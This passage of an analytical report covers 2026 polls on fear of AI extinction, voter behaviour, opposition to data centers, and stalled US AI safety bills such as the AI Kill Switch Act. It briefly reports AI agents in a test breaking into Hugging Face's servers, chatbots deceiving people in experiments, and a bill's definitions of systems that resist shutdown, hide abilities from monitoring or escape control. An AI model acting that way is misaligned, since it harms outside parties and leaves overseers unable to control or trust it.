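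Later polls look much more alarming. In a survey for Yahoo, YouGov (2025) found that 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a lower figure, 27 percent, from a poll of voters the following summer. In September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Public First ran a poll for Politico in which 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and many more saw a significant or moderate risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent were concerned about human survival.

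Some pollsters ask about AI more generally. Pew Research Center (2026) has long asked a question about AI in daily life. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

| Poll and date | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Which threat is most likely to cause human extinction | AI 4%, nuclear war 42% |
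| YouGov for Yahoo, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | Likely 53%, unlikely 47% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | How likely it is that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely 27% |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" | More concerned than excited 52%, more excited 9%, equally both 37% |
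| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026 (The Blaze) | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| The same poll | 2,064 adults | Whether to pause AI development or continue | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 (release) | 1,202 adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so or not at all 25% |
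| AP-NORC, October 2026 (Fortune) | American adults | How fast AI is developing | Too fast 64% |

The size of Quinnipiac's sample comes from a Turkish newspaper report, Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

Journalists added up Politico's first three answers and got 63 percent, which produced headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But 26 of those 63 points came from people who called the risk moderate. Someone who accepts AI researchers' median estimate of 5 or 10 percent could reasonably call it that too. The 17 percent who think the end is almost certain do go far beyond what most experts believe.

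Americans' views are similar to those in other countries. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, reports that Politico asked the same questions in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. More than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk, and support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain.

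### How wording moves the answers

In the same month that 4 percent of Americans picked AI as the likeliest cause of extinction, 46 percent of the 20,810 Americans YouGov polled were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Both figures can be accurate, because someone who worries about AI may still think another danger is likelier to cause extinction.

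Answers also depend on the time frame. Rethink Priorities found that 9 percent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. YouGov's question for Yahoo set no time limit, so a respondent could say "likely" because the future is very long. It also had no "not sure" option, although some people probably have no firm opinion about human extinction. More than a fifth of Politico's respondents didn't know whether they wanted a pause. Forcing people to choose counts some who have never thought about the subject as believers and others as sceptics.

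Some poll questions are worded in ways that strongly encourage a particular answer. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects companies to build excellent safeguards could still agree, just as they might agree that lifts or aeroplanes would be dangerous without them. In Politico's poll, people who chose a pause also had to accept that AI is already good enough, and Digi24's account suggests that the alternative mentioned "significant benefits". Neither wording is dishonest, but support for a pause might well be lower if the question stressed China or cancer drugs.

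The Yahoo survey also shows how loosely people hold these beliefs. Sixty-three percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people couldn't control it. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Everyone who answered had to say "likely" or "unlikely" to each, so at least

63 + 61 − 100 = 24 percent

said "likely" to both, which is hard to make sense of. Similarly, 53 percent expected AI to destroy humanity, but only 47 percent expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. (A few may have thought that AI would do centuries of good first.) Probably many people agree with any prediction that sounds plausible when they hear it.

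In another survey, YouGov found that 41 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, fewer than the 46 percent who had been concerned about AI. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. YouGov asked different people at different times, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But AI researchers' answers showed the same kind of mismatch when AI Impacts asked them about loss of control, so wording evidently affects experts' answers too.

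Comparing answers to one question over time is therefore safer than relying on any single figure. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and has hardly moved since. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between. Even support for a pause looks stable. Rethink Priorities found 51 percent in favor and 25 percent against in April 2023, though it worded the question differently from Politico.

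None of these comparisons measures fear of extinction, which may have risen. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans cooled toward AI after two years of warming to it. The shift was largest among young adults, who became more sceptical about its effect on jobs, among other things. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey, similarly found that seven in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic. Young people who have turned against AI may be more worried about finding a first job than about extinction.

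In samples from Germany and China, the psychologists Cornelia Sindermann and Christian Montag and their colleagues found that people who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become distressed, were more afraid of AI. Temperament therefore helps explain who is frightened, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since anxious people are sometimes the first to notice a real danger.

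### Fear for democracy

Americans seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. AI harming the political process was the third most common fear in Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears. The public therefore takes the second catastrophe, the loss of democracy, at least as seriously as extinction.

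Voters can in principle prevent that catastrophe by removing politicians who attack democracy. In a 2020 study, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested whether they would. They asked a national sample of Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates who differed in party, policies and background. Some candidates also supported something undemocratic, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party.

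A candidate who took such a position lost 11.7 percent of his vote share on average. In match-ups like those in real elections, where a candidate's policies usually go with his party, he lost only 3.5 percent. In an otherwise tied race that would leave him with

50 × (1 − 0.035) = 48.25 percent,

which is enough to lose a tied race but not a safe seat. When punishing their own party's candidate meant voting for the other party, only about 13 percent of respondents did it. Democrats and Republicans were about equally forgiving of their own side.

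Imaginary candidates are a weak test, so Graham and Svolik also looked at a real election. The night before Montana voted for a member of Congress in 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with those who voted the next day. Gianforte won, and voters turned away from him mainly in politically moderate precincts.

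A president who replaced officials with AI systems loyal to him, as in one of Forethought's scenarios, would probably do it in steps and give his supporters an excuse for each. Graham and Svolik's results suggest that few of those supporters would switch parties to stop him. One reason for hope is that AI has not yet become a partisan issue in the way courts and voting rules have. In Politico's poll, 58 percent of people who had voted for the Democratic candidate in 2024 wanted a pause. Among Trump voters, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted to continue. Voters who agree across party lines can punish a politician in a primary without helping the other party.

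### Worried people who do little

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important, and on this measure AI hardly registers. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. As Jain points out, 25 percent thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as important. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and did rank it, or

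2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7 percent

of the people who expected AI to end humanity. Rounding makes this figure rough, but it is barely higher than the figure for voters in general. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority.

Most people also keep using the technology. In the Yahoo survey, 58 percent had used a chatbot. A third of these users did so frequently or every day, and 85 percent found it helpful. By early 2026, 67 percent of Americans reported using AI at least a few times in the past month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Quinnipiac found in March that use was rising while opinions were getting worse.

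The number of people willing to act on AI risk falls quickly as action gets harder. More than 100,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against building superintelligence. In June of that year, the group PauseAI brought about 60 people to a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office. A Fortune photograph from the New York City Council's hearing on AI safety in October 2026 shows only a small group with signs outside City Hall, even though the hearing followed an unusually alarming summer for AI. Both gatherings were far smaller than the 1982 nuclear freeze rally, which drew about a million people.

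People may do little because they don't mean what they say, and the contradictory answers in the Yahoo survey support this. They may also think the danger is real but far off, and reasonably put this month's rent first. In that survey, 32 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, while 47 percent expected the same for humanity. This gap looks like optimism bias, but it could also reflect a sensible guess that the worst effects will come after they die.

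Or people may see no action that would help. The AP-NORC poll found little confidence in either party to manage AI, and Quinnipiac found that 74 percent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust everyone in a position to act will not expect much from calling one of them. Kim Witte's model predicts that such people will feel the threat and then stop thinking about it. One way to check this explanation is to see what the same public does when it can stop something.

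### Data centers

AI companies need data centers, which are large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often water. Each one has to be built in a particular place, where a county board can refuse to allow it.

People do act against data centers. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a company was planning a huge data center for OpenAI and Oracle, residents collected enough signatures in early 2026 to force a local vote. Their measure dealt with who pays for such buildings, not with whether AI is safe. It would require the city to ask voters before creating expensive tax districts like the one that helped finance the project.

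Most opposition to data centers also isn't about extinction risk. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March survey, 65 percent opposed a data center in their own community. The most common reasons were electricity costs (72 percent) and water use (64 percent). Both complaints would be just as valid if the data centers weren't used for AI, so it would be a mistake to count these people as evidence that the public is mobilizing against extinction risk.

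Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* calls fear of extinction and opposition to data centers two distinct channels of opposition to the same thing. The people who hold these views overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports midterm exit polls in which voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Either attitude could cause the other. Someone whose electricity bill has gone up because of a data center may well become more willing to believe bad things about AI.

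These campaigns could slow AI down, whatever their motives, because companies need data centers to train larger models. But they are a clumsy way to reduce the risk. If a county turns down a data center, the company may build it in the next county or abroad, where it doesn't have to test its models any more carefully.

### The midterm elections

Americans elected a new Congress in November 2026, less than two months after Coxon's resignation. In exit polls from CBS News (2026), voters picking their most important issue from a list most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate survey of about 80,000 voters. Voters who chose democracy were especially likely to call government corruption crucial, so most of them were probably thinking about politicians rather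 than AI.

More than half of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote, though not the most crucial issue. That is more than one might expect given AI's low salience. But roughly nine in ten said the same of corruption, and about as many of the cost of living, so a voter can call many issues major factors and still decide on only one.

How people voted is more informative. Most Republicans opposed having a data center built near them, but most of those opponents still voted for Republican candidates. Opponents of data centers as a whole mostly backed Democrats. This is similar to what Graham and Svolik found about democracy, in that voters have real preferences on the issue but few will change parties over it.

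Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centers central to their campaigns and won, but how much the issue helped is unclear. Democrats did well in general, which CBS News (2026) attributes mainly to the economy and dislike of President Trump. Anyone arguing that AI decided the election would have to show that these candidates did better than other Democrats in similar places.

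### Is it irrational to fear AI and use it?

Someone who says AI may kill her children and then asks a chatbot to plan their birthday party can look like a hypocrite. The usual defence is that her decision makes no difference. To test it, suppose she pays $240 a year to a company with an annual revenue of $50 billion. By cancelling, she removes about one part in

$50,000,000,000 ÷ $240 ≈ 208 million

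of its revenue. If the company's progress slowed in proportion, a year's boycott would delay it by about 0.15 seconds.

This looks like a complete defence, but when the stakes are large enough, even a tiny effect can matter. Suppose that delaying AI by a full year would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average that would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive, and her share would be

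80 million ÷ 208 million ≈ 0.4 lives.

Hardly any charity claims to do as much with $240. If she believes these numbers, she should cancel today. Being only one customer in millions is no excuse, because the same reasoning would justify never voting.

The better defence is that the estimate relies on too many assumptions. Delaying one company does not delay the whole industry. If she cancels, investors may cover the loss, and rival companies will carry on at the same speed. If only a hundredth of the estimated effect remains, her boycott saves 0.004 lives on average. She may also be using the free version, which costs the company money. And she could give the $240 to people who campaign for a law, which might do more good than withholding it from one of several companies.

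So it is consistent for her to use a chatbot and want strict limits on the companies that make it, just as a driver can support a fuel tax and keep driving. The tax would apply to every driver, and a law on AI would apply to every company. Customers are in a similar position to the two racing companies in the earlier example, which needed a fine to make them careful.

Someone who thinks extinction is likely and does nothing is harder to defend. She may have looked for something useful to do and found nothing. But most people in The Argument's poll who expected extinction probably never looked, and for them "I can't make a difference" may be a way to avoid finding out whether they can. Still, many of them may have meant only that extinction sounded plausible when the pollster asked.

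### Which view predicted this best?

The alarm of September 2026 doesn't seem to have changed broad attitudes toward AI much. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans that spring to choose words for their feelings about AI, they most often picked "cautious" (54 percent), followed by "concerned" (47 percent). Their demands were fairly moderate too. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. People who think the alarm is irrational were right that answers about extinction are unstable, and that a sixth of the public believes something almost no evidence supports. But they should also have expected fear to exceed what the evidence supports and lead to demands for drastic action, and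 most people's demands were milder than that.

The public heard that AI might kill everyone, stayed calm, and mostly chose precautions over a permanent ban. Those who trust people to handle bad news predicted this response best. Digi24 also reports that majorities in several countries said they would let their own country fall behind in AI if that meant a safer approach. This is easy to say in a survey, where nobody has to give up a cure or a pay rise, but it is some evidence that people can think beyond their own group's advantage.

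Pessimists about human wisdom expected people to know about a danger to everyone and neglect it, and so far most people have done so. Those who trusted the public predicted its behavior much less accurately. Their best evidence comes from visible emergencies like the London bombings.

It is less clear which kind of pessimist was right. The same public that hardly protests against superintelligence has stopped or delayed billions of dollars' worth of data centers, so it doesn't seem to feel too little or reason too badly to act on complicated threats from the AI industry. Rising bills are easier to feel than a small chance of extinction, though, so numbing may still be part of the explanation. But the record fits Einstein's complaint about institutions better than Anders's complaint about feeling. People act when a local board has to listen to them, and voters have had few comparable ways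 to influence how companies train and test their models. A fairer test of the public would be a primary election in which two otherwise similar candidates disagreed about AI safety, so that voters could act on their fear without leaving their party.

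## What policymakers have done

Legislators could influence how AI companies train or test their models with a single law, while few voters have any influence over this. By 1 December 2026, the United States Congress had passed none of the main bills on catastrophic AI risk, although both parties had helped write them and polls suggested that most voters approved of them. Politicians may misjudge the danger, have little to gain by acting on it, or have thought about it and come to a different view.

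### Politicians' judgment

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) found that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to common errors in choice problems as people outside politics, and more prone to some. The politicians were more inclined to keep paying for a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and to stick with whichever policy the researchers described as the existing one. The wording of a risky choice also swayed them strongly. (In the classic example, people gamble more readily when outcomes are described as deaths than as lives saved, though the numbers are the same.) They also weighed the future against the present differently from other people.

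Attachment to existing policy probably matters most for AI. A legislator who has it might defend a safety-testing law that was already in force but refuse to create one.

Expert advisers do not seem to prevent these mistakes, according to Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*. It also cites a 2016 study by Dan Butler and Adam Dynes, in which American state and local politicians discounted the opinions of constituents they disagreed with. But *In a League of Their Own* notes that some studies find mostly similarities between politicians and the public, some find mostly differences, and others fall in between. It would be rash to call politicians worse judges than voters, but there is little reason to expect them to correct voters' errors.

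### Why preparedness wins few votes

Voters' errors can also shape what a clear-headed politician does. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money sent after a disaster, but on average they did not respond to money spent beforehand on things like flood protection and firefighter training. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

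Several things may explain why politicians get more credit for disaster relief than for preparedness. Relief mostly arrives as payments to individuals, and journalists film it. Preparedness benefits everyone a little, often after the president who paid for it has left office, and nobody can see the damage a flood would have done without it. Government spending has favored relief. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that only 3 percent of federal disaster money went to preparedness from 1985 to 2010.

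The incentive is even worse for a risk that may never materialize. Suppose the chance of human extinction from AI during a president's four-year term is 2 percent, and a costly safety law would reduce it to 1 percent. In 98 of every 100 such terms, humanity would survive with or without the law. In one term the law would prevent extinction, and in one it would fail. The law would save 80 million people on average, but voters could never see it work. The term in which it saved everyone would look to them like the 98 in which it made no difference, and in all 99 they would see only what the law cost.

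A president who neglected the levees can still send relief money after a flood, and voters can punish the president for that negligence. Neither would be possible after human extinction.

Politicians may be too pessimistic about voters, however. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, which found that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators were more willing to fund relief. It is easier to tell a researcher that you support preparedness than to remember it when voting, so both findings could be right. The research at WashU attributes weak support to a lack of information about what preparedness achieves, and politicians could supply that information.

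A politician can also get credit for passing a law before anyone knows whether it works, especially if the law has a name like the Kill Switch Act. Smaller accidents can make the danger visible in time to act. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, described this as the normal way Congress works: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*).

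### What has passed and what has stalled

By that standard, the summer of 2026 should have been enough. The table shows where the main measures stood at the start of December.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Creates a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | No vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Makes large developers keep the ability to shut systems down, and lets the government order it | In a House committee |
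| FRONTIER Act | Requires safety assessments, outside audits and incident reports | Under revision, no vote |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI until a new department has written rules | In committee in both chambers |
| White House Accord | Commits six companies to internal controls and outside auditors | Signed, voluntary |
| California's frontier AI law | Requires published safety plans and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers | Binding since January 2026 |
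| New York's RAISE Act | Sets similar duties | Passed, binding from January 2027 |
| Illinois laws on therapy and hiring | Restrict AI therapy and discriminatory use of AI by employers | Binding |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Require checks on AI used in, for example, hiring and credit | Passed, but delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US–China dialogue | Sets up talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed, no binding limits |

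Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill in 2025. In September 2026 they wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, citing the attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a burst of bipartisan cooperation after Jacob Coxon's resignation. But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its recess, which was about to start and would last until after the election. Stanciuc reports that Republican senator Rick Scott asked the Associated Press, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other unfinished business, including a budget.

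Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his own AI kill switch bill quickly, which the Senate allows only if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, according to the investment blogger Mark (2026) in *AI kill switch bill is dead*.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who lead the progressive wing in Congress, went furthest. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that their bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Researchers have caught existing chatbots deceiving people in experiments, so the ban, read literally,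 could cover products that millions use. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted something "more measured".

On 14 September, President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and a week later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce it.

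His administration has sometimes intervened against the companies, however. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control order that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline, because officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu complains in *AI already too powerful* that the government had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies. The administration was evidently willing to shut a model down, but it had no agreed procedure for deciding when to do so.

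Most of the binding American law on AI comes from the states, and the federal government has tried to limit it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws. The White House then opposed some state bills directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia later beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary, by 69.5 percent to 30.5. His win suggests that supporting AI safety rules doesn't ruin a Republican's chances, though primaries depend on many things.

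The European delay applies to rules about uses of AI such as hiring and credit. The EU's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which cover risks such as loss of control, have applied since August 2025. Critics who care mainly about present harms therefore have more reason to be disappointed by the delay than those who worry mainly about extinction.

The November election gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January. Members of both parties have also founded an AI safety caucus, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Using the seat counts that Lau and colleagues give, Democrats would need at least

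290 − 259 = 31 Republicans in the House and 67 − 56 = 11 in the Senate.

Rob Wiblin, a podcaster, wants a much slower AI race but thinks this is hard to achieve at current levels of concern. He expects easier progress on widely supported measures, such as whistleblower protections, and on provisions attached to bills the president can hardly refuse to sign.

### A close look at the Kill Switch Act

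Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach at Hugging Face. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, 2026), which suggests that the bill was not a rushed response to the news.

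The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. A company could appeal, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

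Four things count as a covered incident:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a system escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

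Each counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

The breach at Hugging Face began in a structured test. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the breach would "probably not" have triggered the bill, and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also doubts it would qualify. This is open to argument, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents plainly left when they broke into another company's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could rely on that phrase. They could also point out that the company test refers to technology that others can use, whereas the breach involved an unreleased model, according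 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The exclusion has a good purpose. Safety researchers try to make models misbehave in the laboratory so that they can fix the problems before release. If companies had to report every such misbehaviour to the government and risk a shutdown order, they would have a reason to test less. A better clause would exempt misbehaviour that stays inside the test and count any that reaches people or computers outside it. California's law already has a narrower exemption for incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. It excludes only evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour.

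Outside testing, the definition is very broad. Under a literal reading, a shop's AI assistant that gives customers unauthorized refunds could be pursuing an unintended goal, and the developer might have to report it to Homeland Security.

A kill switch also helps only if someone knows when to use it, and the researchers running OpenAI's test did not. OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, which was faster than the bill would have required. Two other proposals seem to address what went wrong more directly. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and bills by Hawley and Chris Murphy and by Lori Trahan would make companies liable when their agents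 hack someone.

The dates rule out panic as the reason for the gap in the Kill Switch Act. More likely, the sponsors had a bill ready when the news broke and used the news to promote it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the breach and the weak safeguards on Anthropic's models. The exclusion was still there in late November. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s, when he wrote that advocates keep solutions ready and attach them to whatever problem has just caught the public's attention.

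Reusing an old draft is often better than starting from nothing. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and members later complained that they barely had time to read it. Lieu makes the same point about AI, writing, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Wiblin, who expects a worse accident to leave the public furious and most legislators without the knowledge to respond well, wants people to draft careful laws now. The Kill Switch Act suggests that they should also check an old draft against the new accident before announcing it.

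Nonpublic information that companies give the department under the bill would be exempt from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy makes sense, since a report may describe a security flaw that others could exploit. But the exemption has no time limit and also covers harmless details, so the public might never hear about incidents that a company prefers not to mention or that officials fear would cause panic.

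### The case against binding rules

Opponents most often cite competition with China. If American companies have to slow down and Chinese ones do not, China may get superintelligence first, and the world would lose whatever extra care the Americans would have taken. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The two countries are in the same kind of race as two companies, but on a larger scale and with no one to fine them.

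The argument is strong against a long pause by one country alone. Even Casar acknowledged that critics object to a domestic pause without an international agreement, and his bill would require the government to seek such an agreement. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report accidents or keep an off switch, since neither would slow training much. Trump also said that the United States is ahead "by a lot", and a country with a big lead can take some precautions without falling behind. His administration has not always treated the race as decisive. Lau and colleagues report that by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then.

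Opponents also say that nobody knows enough to write good rules. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and neither threshold is based on a measurement of danger. A badly chosen threshold could burden safe systems and miss dangerous ones that use computing power more efficiently. This uncertainty is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that are hard to change, but not to oppose incident reports, which would give regulators some of the facts they lack.

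Speaker Johnson and Trump worry about losing AI's benefits. Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump expects AI to do more for the economy than oil or the internet did. The strength of their objection, like Andreessen's, depends on how long a rule would delay something useful. A ban on all advanced training could delay it for years, while requiring a functioning off switch would probably cause almost no delay.

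The last objection is that large companies will capture the regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate to license powerful AI models as early as May 2023, although Rahm Emanuel, once Barack Obama's chief of staff, later told the Associated Press that he had never known an industry to ask for regulation. OpenAI could easily afford a licence that costs millions to obtain, but the expense could put a small rival out of business.

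The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are both meant to deal with this by applying to big developers. But a company can also capture regulators by getting a weak rule that blocks a strong one. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In June, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use a similar provision in the draft the bill grew out of to get state laws struck down in court. Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now wants it to override only weaker state laws, but the other, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed by the end of November.

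### Why so little has passed

Congress may have passed nothing so far partly because it has had little time. It took about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed to pass its main law against accounting fraud, and did so only after a second huge company, WorldCom, had admitted to fraud as well. The Kill Switch Act was four months old in December. If nothing has passed by the end of 2027, lack of time will no longer be a good explanation.

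For now, incentives seem to explain the inaction better than the alternatives do. Modest and drastic measures were both sitting in committee. If disagreement about the risk were the main obstacle, the modest ones should have moved faster, because a legislator who puts the danger at 1 percent can support an off switch and still oppose a ban. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The institute campaigns for regulation, so the true figure may be lower, but there was no obvious public opposition to overcome. The sponsors lacked a reason for House leaders to devote scarce time to the subject just before an election. Legislators also have some reason to fear the industry. In 2025 investors and executives, including Andreessen's firm, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100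 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

Honest disagreement explains more about which laws people want. Steinhauser and Sanders both fear superintelligence but disagree about a ban, and Trahan and Obernolte wrote a bill together before disagreeing over state laws. Some opponents may also think the danger is real but expect federal officials to handle it badly. In Jones's terms, these opponents would disagree with supporters about *e*, the share of the risk a law would remove, more than about *p*.

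Misjudgment has the least direct evidence. No one has tested members of Congress on AI the way Sheffer and colleagues tested politicians on other choices. Trump's "hoax" post looks like a misjudgment, because researchers with nothing to gain from a hoax share the fear, but a president who wants an AI boom would have reason to write it whatever he believed.

Researchers could get better evidence of why legislators disagree about AI safety bills by asking them anonymously how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how much a given bill would reduce the risk. If the bill's supporters and opponents gave similar answers, different views of the risk would not explain their disagreement. Once Congress holds votes on AI safety, researchers could also compare the votes of retiring members with those of colleagues from the same party who still face voters and donors. A difference would suggest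 that incentives affect how members vote.

An experiment could also test for misjudgment. Researchers would tell half of a group of legislators that safety tests are already compulsory and ask whether to repeal the requirement, and tell the other half that tests are voluntary and ask whether to make them compulsory. The costs and benefits would be identical. If many more of the first half wanted compulsory tests, the preference for existing policy that Sheffer and colleagues found would be affecting AI policy too. (The researchers would have to use an imaginary country, since legislators presumably know their own law.)

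If legislators rush to vote on new laws after the next serious accident, the content of those laws will help show whether they learned from it or overreacted. Legislators who had learned would fix the weakness that the accident exposed.

### Workers, patients and other countries

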